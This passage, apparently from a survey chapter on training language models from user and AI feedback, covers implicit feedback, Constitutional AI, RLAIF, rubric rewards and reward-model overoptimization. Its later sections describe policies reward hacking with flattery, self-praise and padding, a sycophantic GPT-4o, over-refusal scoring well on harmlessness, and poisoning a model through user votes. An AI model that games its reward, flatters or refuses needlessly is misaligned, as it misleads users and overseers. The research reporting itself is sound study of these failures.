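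The shoppers' ratings had little to do with translation quality. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores didn't correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one title for bean plants 1.0 on average, while the annotators gave it 4.66. Shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or the whole purchase. However, the annotators also agreed poorly with one another, with a kappa of 0.12, so star ratings may be a poor way to judge strings of keywords.

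The implicit feedback came from searches on eBay. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it to find English listings, and the shopper clicked on one of the translated titles. Kreutzer and colleagues assumed that a good title uses the shopper's own words. One person searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that used "cerradura" for "lock". The title contained one of the two query words, so it scored 0.5. During training, the model received a reward for each word that matched the query. The researchers had to combine this reward with ordinary imitation because otherwise the model would have learned to write only the query words.

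| Training | BLEU | Query words in the title |
|---|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Star ratings as the reward | 28.19 | not reported |
| Random ratings as the reward | 28.19 | not reported |
| Past translations from the search log | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| The same, with a reward for query words | 34.52 | 68.1% |

Star ratings worked no better than random numbers. The search signal helped, but nearly all of the improvement in BLEU came from showing the model product titles, which it had never seen before. Training on past translations from the star-rating log worked just as well (34.47 BLEU), so the clicks don't explain that improvement. The searches mainly improved word choice, as measured by the same match that the model was trained on.

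### Complaints in chat logs

Chatbot users often use their next message to say what was wrong with a reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, while LMSYS's users were mostly comparing chatbots. The researchers labelled every message after the first in about 100 conversations. Feedback, most of it negative, appeared in 58% of second messages in LMSYS and 88% in WildChat, and in nearly all messages from the fifth onwards.

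These shares are probably too high for typical use. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had picked out feedback, and the WildChat sample had only 34 conversations. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the messages in the whole WildChat collection. By their count, about 45% of follow-up messages repeated or corrected the request or praised the answer, and the rest were new requests. Praise made up 1.25% of all messages.

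Praise is also risky to train on. Liu and colleagues found that people often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. They therefore concentrated on complaints and tested whether the content of a complaint helps, beyond the fact that somebody complained. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticised answers, either from the original question alone or with the complaint as well. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the rewritten answer to the original question. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results with complaints from WildChat:

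| | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Rewritten from the question | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint in training helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short questions may just be easier, and that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A complaint such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" teaches the model to supply something the first message didn't mention. That helps with vague requests, but a model that learns to guess at unstated wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely.

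Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of the problem to the AI judges. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 70% to 89%, and the share that Qwen3-8B fixed from 26% to 53%. Yet when an AI judge compared the revisions, it preferred those written without feedback.

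The clearest evidence comes from answers in which the researchers had deliberately inserted an error. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when it had feedback, and the judge preferred the corrected answer in just 55% of them. In real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected answer 34% of the time, but the automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human annotator on these conversations (kappa 0.24). An earlier result from Liu and colleagues fits this account. The reward model they used preferred the rewrite based on the complaint in 48% of LMSYS cases when it could see the complaint, but in only 19% when it couldn't.

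Judges that overlook corrections can't be the whole explanation, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions rather than training, and they first removed feedback that wouldn't apply to other people with the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. That was just over half of the feedback. Training on it would make the default answer worse for most people.

### Training on the user's next message

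In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) turn the user's next message into a training signal without a reward model or a rewritten answer. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

The program then gives the model the original question again, along with the user's reply as a hint about the future. The model doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates the probability of each token in its old one. The signal for token yᵢ is

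Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]

where x is the conversation so far and o is the user's next message. Suppose the hint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03. The signals are log(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 and log(0.03/0.60) = −3.0. Training uses these numbers as advantages, as in the section on RLHF, so it hardly changes "YES" and strongly discourages carrying on after it. The model answers later questions without any hint, so it has to learn to stop after the first word.

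On average, this is equivalent to training the model to imitate how it would behave with the hint, so the method is called self-distillation. It depends on the model understanding the complaint. It needs no separate step to discard irrelevant messages. For example, when a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the signals were close to zero throughout.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The conversations provided about 50,000 examples, each containing an answer and the message that followed it. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval checks automatically whether a model has followed precise instructions.

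| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |

The smallest model gained most on AlpacaEval 2 but got worse on the hard prompts, which are mainly mathematics and coding. Most of the other changes were small. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these logs, so the users were complaining about those models rather than the ones being trained. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9, so the gains came from the users' messages rather than from copying GPT.

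The method treats a whole message as one signal, although a message may contain several requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts. Suppose a user corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and then requests an unrelated poem. The correction should change the model's default behaviour, but a kitchen analogy suits only some answers, and the request for a poem gives no information about the first answer. Qwen3-8B sorted parts of real users' messages this way and classed 19% as general corrections, 43% as optional refinements and 38% as of no use.

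Their method trains one small add-on to the model on the corrections and a second to decide whether a finished answer needs refinement. On MemoryBench, which tests learning from simulated feedback, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for self-distillation on whole messages. It raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model from 49.8 to 53.2, while self-distillation lowered it to 48.7. With real feedback, the method improved Ministral's win rate on new user requests by only about one point. Li and colleagues judged the simulated feedback relevant, specific and usable for 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for the real logs. Results from simulated users therefore probably overstate what a deployed system would learn.

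### Reinforcement learning from conversations

Jin and colleagues have the model rewrite an answer to address the user's complaint, then use the rewrite and the original as a preference pair for DPO. They also give the model a summary of what each user seems to like, a form of personalization discussed in a later section. A second version ranks 64 answers to each request using a reward model that takes this summary as input.

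Both versions greatly improved Llama-3.1-8B, but other training on the same requests improved it almost as much on standard tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.9% to 35.2% with rewrites based on complaints, and to 34.7% with rewrites that ignored them. With the reward model it reached 77.9%, compared with 77.0% when the reward model had no information about the user. The users' messages made more difference when an AI judge considered how each person would rate the answers. In that test, the win rate against ChatGPT's original answers rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with complaints and to 46.3% without them.

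Filtering mattered even more, because without a reward model to discard bad rewrites and low-quality examples, training on complaints improved the score on real users' requests by 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The method therefore still relied on a reward model trained on preferences that others had collected. Jin and colleagues had also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the logs with Llama's, so some complaints may not have applied to the new answers.

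### When learning on the job makes a model worse

These experiments trained a model once, on a fixed log, or for a fairly short time. A system that keeps learning after release trains on the results of its own earlier training, so mistakes can build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each simulated day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted, and that night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 such trials, some lasting a simulated year.

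The first task was shopping in an online store, scored out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the smaller model rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. Giving it the user's reaction as well didn't help, and those runs averaged 5 after a year.

A separate judge model, which stayed fixed during each run and was given only the request and the user's reaction, did better with users who spoke plainly. With more realistic users, it scored politeness as approval. In one case, the model being trained had bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly "for trying" and left. The judge gave this its top score. Three of five runs collapsed after one night of training on such thanks.

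Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most 10% of their training examples were failures, so bad examples don't readily explain the decline. There were only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that was given the outcome, but nobody has yet tested whether this scarcity caused the decline.

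The second task was customer service, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly. The judge identified their thanks accurately, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training only on real successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, because most successes involved airline bookings and the model got worse at everything else. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance, but the difference on airline tasks alone was clear (2% versus 35%).

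These were very small models with simulated users, and in the shop the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. Larger models may judge themselves better. But even a model that interprets reactions well can't learn from them what the user didn't know, and chatbot users often ask about facts, medicine or code they can't check. Approval can also mislead developers of large models, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o (see the section on training for approval).

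### Manipulation and privacy

Anyone with an account can give feedback, including people who want to corrupt the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's prompts and votes could teach a model false claims about an imaginary animal, fake financial news or insecure programming habits. A few hundred votes were enough, the model's general test scores barely changed, and both KTO and DPO were vulnerable. The experiments used simulated votes and models with 7 billion parameters, and malicious examples made up 10% of the training data in the main tests. A large provider's data would dilute them far more, although the paper cites evidence that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. Limiting how much any one account can contribute would be an obvious precaution.

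The same logs contain whatever people have told the chatbot, and a model trained on them may repeat some of it to others. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations, but people who type a complaint may not realise it could become training data, and they are even less likely to expect this of their mouse movements. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent. Training a small model on the user's own device, the setting Kongsilp had in mind, would keep the conversations private, but the model could then learn from only one person's reactions.

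## Can AI judgements stand in for human ones?

AI judgements can partly stand in for human ones. A language model can compare two responses as a labeler does, and for broad qualities, such as whether a summary is good, training on its choices has worked about as well as training on people's. But AI judges have less information about what a particular group of people wants, and a policy can learn to exploit flaws they fail to detect. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for training on AI judgements. Lambert traces its development from pairwise preferences to the rubrics that developers now use on tasks without checkable answers.

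### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced human labels for harmlessness with a list of written principles. Its researchers objected to their earlier method because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, and because nobody could read tens of thousands of labels and work out what a model would learn from them. The list of principles is short enough to read, and developers can change it without collecting new labels.

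The first phase starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which therefore tends to comply with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A program then prompts the model to critique its reply, and its critique is that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the reply, the model advises against hacking. The program repeats the critique and revision four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers then fine-tune a pre-trained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful. They used 182,831 provocative prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest.

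The models' critiques of their own responses were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised responses were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model compares them using a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The label is the probability that the feedback model gives to response A, rather than just its choice. The researchers combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning.

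A probability changes the reward model's loss slightly. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

which is smallest when d = log(p / (1 − p)). This became important when the researchers had the feedback model reason in writing before choosing. It then gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a label of 0.99 asks for a reward gap of 4.6. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The team limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that no label asked for a gap above 0.41.

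Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. It hardly ever evaded a question. But the comparison favoured the new model, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to choose replies that explained the model's objections over evasive ones when both were harmless. The workers who supplied the older training labels had no such instruction. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better description of the goal, not from the switch from human to AI judgements.

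Too much training made the model harsh, or led it to add reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and this seemed to help.

### Human labels against AI labels

Unlike *Constitutional AI*, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels on equal terms. The researchers had the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models label the pairs in existing human preference data, then trained one small PaLM 2 policy on each set of labels. People then judged the policies' outputs. The table gives each policy's win rate against the fine-tuned model from which both started.

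| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, summaries | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Win rate, helpful replies | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies, so people had no clear preference. Its lead on harmlessness is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Evaluators marked each reply separately as harmful or harmless, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%.

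The team estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human labels. Adding the AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone.

The equal win rates are surprising because the AI labels often disagreed with the human ones. With the best instructions, the AI judge matched the human choice on 78% of summaries, 69% of helpful replies and 72% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people in the original summarization work, but they had kept only pairs on which the labeler was confident, and those are easier to judge. For summaries, reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices with 74.2% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. The human-trained reward model had probably learned some preferences peculiar to the labelers who made the dataset, which the people who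 judged the final policies may not have shared.

The team also had the judge score responses directly during training, without a reward model. The judge assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average score weighted by those probabilities. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's labels were used to train a reward model. A reward model trained on the policy's early responses becomes outdated as the policy changes. Direct scoring avoids this problem because the judge does not learn from those responses.

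### Order, length and a judge's own style

The order in which AI judges read two responses affects which one they choose. Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. The largest model did so for 18% of pairs and the smallest for 56%. Random choices would give 50%, so quality had little effect on the smallest model's choices. When the models chose the same position twice, the largest nearly always chose the first response, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second.

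The usual remedy for position bias is to average the judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses. If a judge gives response A a 0.7 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label becomes 0.55, which correctly shows that the judge can barely tell the responses apart. Averaging removes the overall advantage of a position but can't supply information that the judge missed.

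Human and AI judges both favour longer text. Summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. Other features of style can also mislead judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results from RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge still recognises the better of two answers when they differ in style. The accuracy of one 70-billion-parameter reward model ranged from 92% to 54%, depending on the styles. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on more carefully checked data, ranged from 97% to 87%.

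An AI judge may also favour text that resembles its own, which is most worrying when the same model writes the responses, supplies the reward and scores the final test. In Lee and colleagues' helpfulness experiment with direct scoring, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, yet people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. Any bias the judge had towards its own style did not prevent a real improvement, though the experiment did not measure that bias.

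### Sending the hard cases to people

If AI labels are right about most easy pairs, developers can save human effort for the rest, but they need a way to find the wrong labels without checking them all. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and then checked how well the reward model agreed with them. Suppose GPT-4o preferred A to B. If the reward model scores A well above B, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the scores are close, or B is slightly ahead, a person labels the pair. If B is far ahead, the program reverses the label without human review. The next reward model trains on the trusted labels and several copies of each human label, and the process repeats.

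The table compares policies trained with DPO on each set of labels against the model they started from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, so GPT-4o did not judge policies trained on its own labels.

| Labels | Anthropic's chat data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people, chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
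| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On the chat data, training on GPT-4o's labels alone produced no improvement. Human labels on a few well-chosen pairs did better than human labels on all of them, perhaps because the method also leaves doubtful examples out of reward model training. The reward model's 89.6% accuracy on the chat data calls for caution, because Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had agreed only about 63% of the time when that kind of data was collected. The labels in this experiment may have been unusually consistent.

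Liu and colleagues mixed human and AI labels on a much larger scale, in a collection of 40 million preference pairs, a small part of which people checked. For each remaining pair that needed a new label, the program showed the AI judges similar pairs that people had already judged. In a test of the first round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the resulting reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-judged pairs added 0.9 points to the gain from AI judges alone.

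The value of human labels in this project, however, depended on how people made them. When people saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. With notes from a language model on what a good answer should contain, the gain was 1.1 points. It was largest, at 3.2 points, when people also followed a strict procedure and could use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants, while remaining responsible for the verdict.

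### Is AI feedback only second-hand human feedback?

In early experiments, AI judges that had not learned from preference pairs still produced useful labels. Lee and colleagues' judges had learned to follow instructions but had not been through reinforcement learning, and the feedback model in the main version of *Constitutional AI* was a pre-trained model with a few worked examples. These results contradict the objection, taken literally, that an AI judge just repeats preferences people supplied during its training. A model can apparently learn a good deal about what people consider harmful or well written from ordinary text.

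That knowledge still comes from humans, and AI judging can help a policy use it without adding anything new. For example, the policy that had its own starting model as judge improved because the model could identify better answers than it usually wrote, and training closed some of that gap.

The objection is stronger when the missing information is about particular people. Xu and colleagues ran their method for five rounds with no human labels, and accuracy on the chat data rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human labels, it reached 87.7%. More rounds of checking a judge's answers against each other can't reveal what these labelers wanted. Most of today's judges are also assistants that their developers trained on human preferences, so a team that uses one inherits the choices of those developers' labelers.

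### Judges that reason before they choose

Generative reward models are the judges described earlier that write a critique before choosing a response. Writing out the reasoning helps most when a judge has to work out the answer. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively better, Liu and colleagues report 59.8% accuracy for GPT-4o. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini got 74.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 86.2% at its highest. Liu and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter reward model, which outputs only a score, got 80.0%. It did better than o3-mini on questions of knowledge (76.6% against 67.5%), where longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact, but much worse on code (78.6% against 100%), where longer reasoning can uncover a bug.

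Reasoning also makes judging slower and more expensive. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes using a fast reward model for most comparisons and a reasoning judge only when the reward model's uncertainty is high.

Li and colleagues, whose EnGRICH method checks a judge's critique against points learned from human comments, turn the result into a score. If a critique gets m points right, misses u and misstates e, it earns

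q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, misses two and misstates one scores 6 / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.6. A misstatement lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge's total reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, however persuasive the critique, and 1 + λq for a right one, where λ sets the weight of the critique.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric breaks a judgement into criteria that a judge can check separately. In the simplest version, each criterion has a weight w, the judge sets c to 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

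r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward, such as a match with a known answer, is a rubric with a single criterion. Longer rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the whole answer. They can also help on tasks where a program can check it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either alone.

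Suppose a user writes that they have had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes. One response just tells them to call an ambulance, while another is long and thorough but never tells them to call one.

| Criterion | Weight | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains possible causes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Describes other warning signs | 2 | 0 | 1 |
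| Asks about medicines and past illnesses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests seeing a doctor afterwards | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The long response scores higher, although it leaves out the only advice that matters. Raising the first criterion's weight to 7 would put the short response ahead, but adding a few more minor criteria would reverse the result again. A safer rule is to count the other criteria only if the response meets the first, which gives the long response 0 and leaves the short one at 0.4.

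*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on weighted sums has this effect in practice. Models trained on medical consultations covered more of the rubric, but their answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on separate criteria from physicians. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the loss. Shortening answers recovered almost none of it, so wordiness was not the main cause. The paper's full method, ProRubric, raised appropriateness by 10.8 points without reducing coverage.

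A more accurate judge doesn't solve this, because the fault may lie in what the rubric omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared a medical model trained with a strong judge to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. AI judges gave both verdicts, so the figures alone can't show which was right, but the physicians' criteria in the other study suggest the second was.

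Judges can also misapply a sound rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as ways in which policies win undeserved credit. It plants known biases in a judge to study how a policy finds them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make such tricks less reliable by hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion no longer earns credit every time. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

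### What people still decide

Someone has to choose the principles that an AI judge applies. Anthropic's researchers picked the 16 in *Constitutional AI* informally and said that a wider group should develop future ones (a later section covers public input). Developers have since written much fuller statements of what they want from their models. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says it uses the document in training. The earlier version listed separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the company's guidance for its models around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI says it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

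A judge working from general values still has much to interpret, and people can supply the detail for individual prompts. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), two to six people per training prompt compared two responses, marked whether each leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained their choice. One of the paper's two judges reads these notes whenever it scores a new response to the same prompt. The other learns from the whole collection and then scores responses without the notes. The first stays closer to what people said about a given prompt, but only the second can judge prompts that nobody has annotated.

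People also have to check the AI judges. *Rubric Dropout* regularly compares the training judge with a stronger model, which can reveal that a policy has started to exploit the weaker one's errors. This can't reveal errors that both models share, whereas the physicians' criteria in the medical rubrics exposed what the training reward had missed. Ye and Benton's experiments with stories and research plans, described earlier, had the same limit, since a Claude model stood in for the human expert. Lee and colleagues, whose results were the best early evidence for AI labels, wanted trained human experts to remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

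## What goes wrong when a model is trained to win approval?

Training for approval can fail in two ways. A reward model may give high scores to responses that labelers would reject, or labelers may approve of responses that are false, padded or flattering. Developers can improve a bad reward model by collecting more judgements, but that won't help if most labelers make the same mistake, because the reward model will learn the mistake more accurately.

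### How quality rises and then falls

Overoptimization means training against a reward model past the point where its score tracks human judgement. Measuring it is expensive, because people would have to judge responses at many points in training and for many reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, and optimised a policy against each one. They then scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

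Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, whose true score is set to 0. The true score R then followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means more improvement, and a larger β means the score turns down sooner. The team chose the best-of-n curve from tests with n up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

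To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope, α − 2βd, to zero. This gives d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Increasing the number of responses from 147 to 22,000 would take about 150 times as much computation and lose a quarter of the improvement, even though the small reward model's score kept rising.

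Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. Choosing the highest-scoring response partly selects for errors that raise the score. If the errors have half the variance of true quality, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average only 2 points better. But if the error were only random, a higher score would still mean a better response on average, so quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because the policy starts writing responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

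Larger reward models had a smaller β and so allowed more improvement. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same ones made no difference. A larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

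Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, based on a simulated judge with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with log M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.69 more. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted the results almost as well as its square root, so the exact curve is uncertain.

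Neither experiment used human labels. Both measured how a reward model departs from a judge that is correct by definition, so they don't account for labelers' mistakes.

### DPO has the same problem

DPO can overoptimize even though it trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC on Reddit summaries, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Policies allowed to move far often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

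Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. Neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was a good guide to the quality of its summaries, so a team that tracks only these two measures could easily train for too long.

### Remedies for a faulty reward model

The usual protection is a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' tests, it acted like stopping training early. The policy didn't move as far from the starting model, but at any given distance its true score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still keep a policy from going past the peak in true score, but on this evidence it doesn't raise that peak.

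Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses that they score very differently. If three models score a response 3, 2.8 and 0.5, the average is 2.1, but a cautious developer would use the lowest score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested cautious rules like this with a simulated judge in *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization* (2024). The rules almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and improved results by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimization also required a small KL penalty. However, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or herding?* (2023) that reward models often make the same errors. When they all give a bad response a high score, using the lowest score doesn't help.

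Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because the reward model learns from the policy's current responses. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k rounds, with new labels for each, would add β × d × log k to the true score. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, four rounds would raise it from 1.2 to 4.0. This extrapolation is optimistic because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they didn't test it. Ye and Benton's story-writing experiments provide some evidence that fresh labels help, since graders given criticism of the policy's later stories worked better than one given only criticism of the original model's.

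### Length

People often prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, and reward models can exaggerate that preference. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, correcting for length removed about half of the human-trained policy's lead on summaries, but much less of its lead on helpful replies. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained models with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement they had got from ordinary reward models.

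The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 results in earlier sections come from a method that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). It fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

P(win) = σ(a + b × tanh(ΔL/s))

where a is the difference in quality between the two systems, b is the judge's taste for length, ΔL is the difference in length and s is the typical size of such differences. The full version also adjusts for the difficulty of each prompt. The corrected win rate is the model's prediction when ΔL is 0. If a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and one system's answers are longer by exactly s, it wins 69% of the time before correction and 55% after. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. It also removes credit for length that was useful,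 and it ignores other features of style, such as headings and lists.

Developers can also penalise length during training, since correcting the score doesn't stop a policy from learning to pad its answers. When Rafailov and colleagues did this with DPO, the policy still overoptimised, possibly more than without the penalty. Length seems to be only one of several features that a policy can exploit.

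### Agreeing with the user

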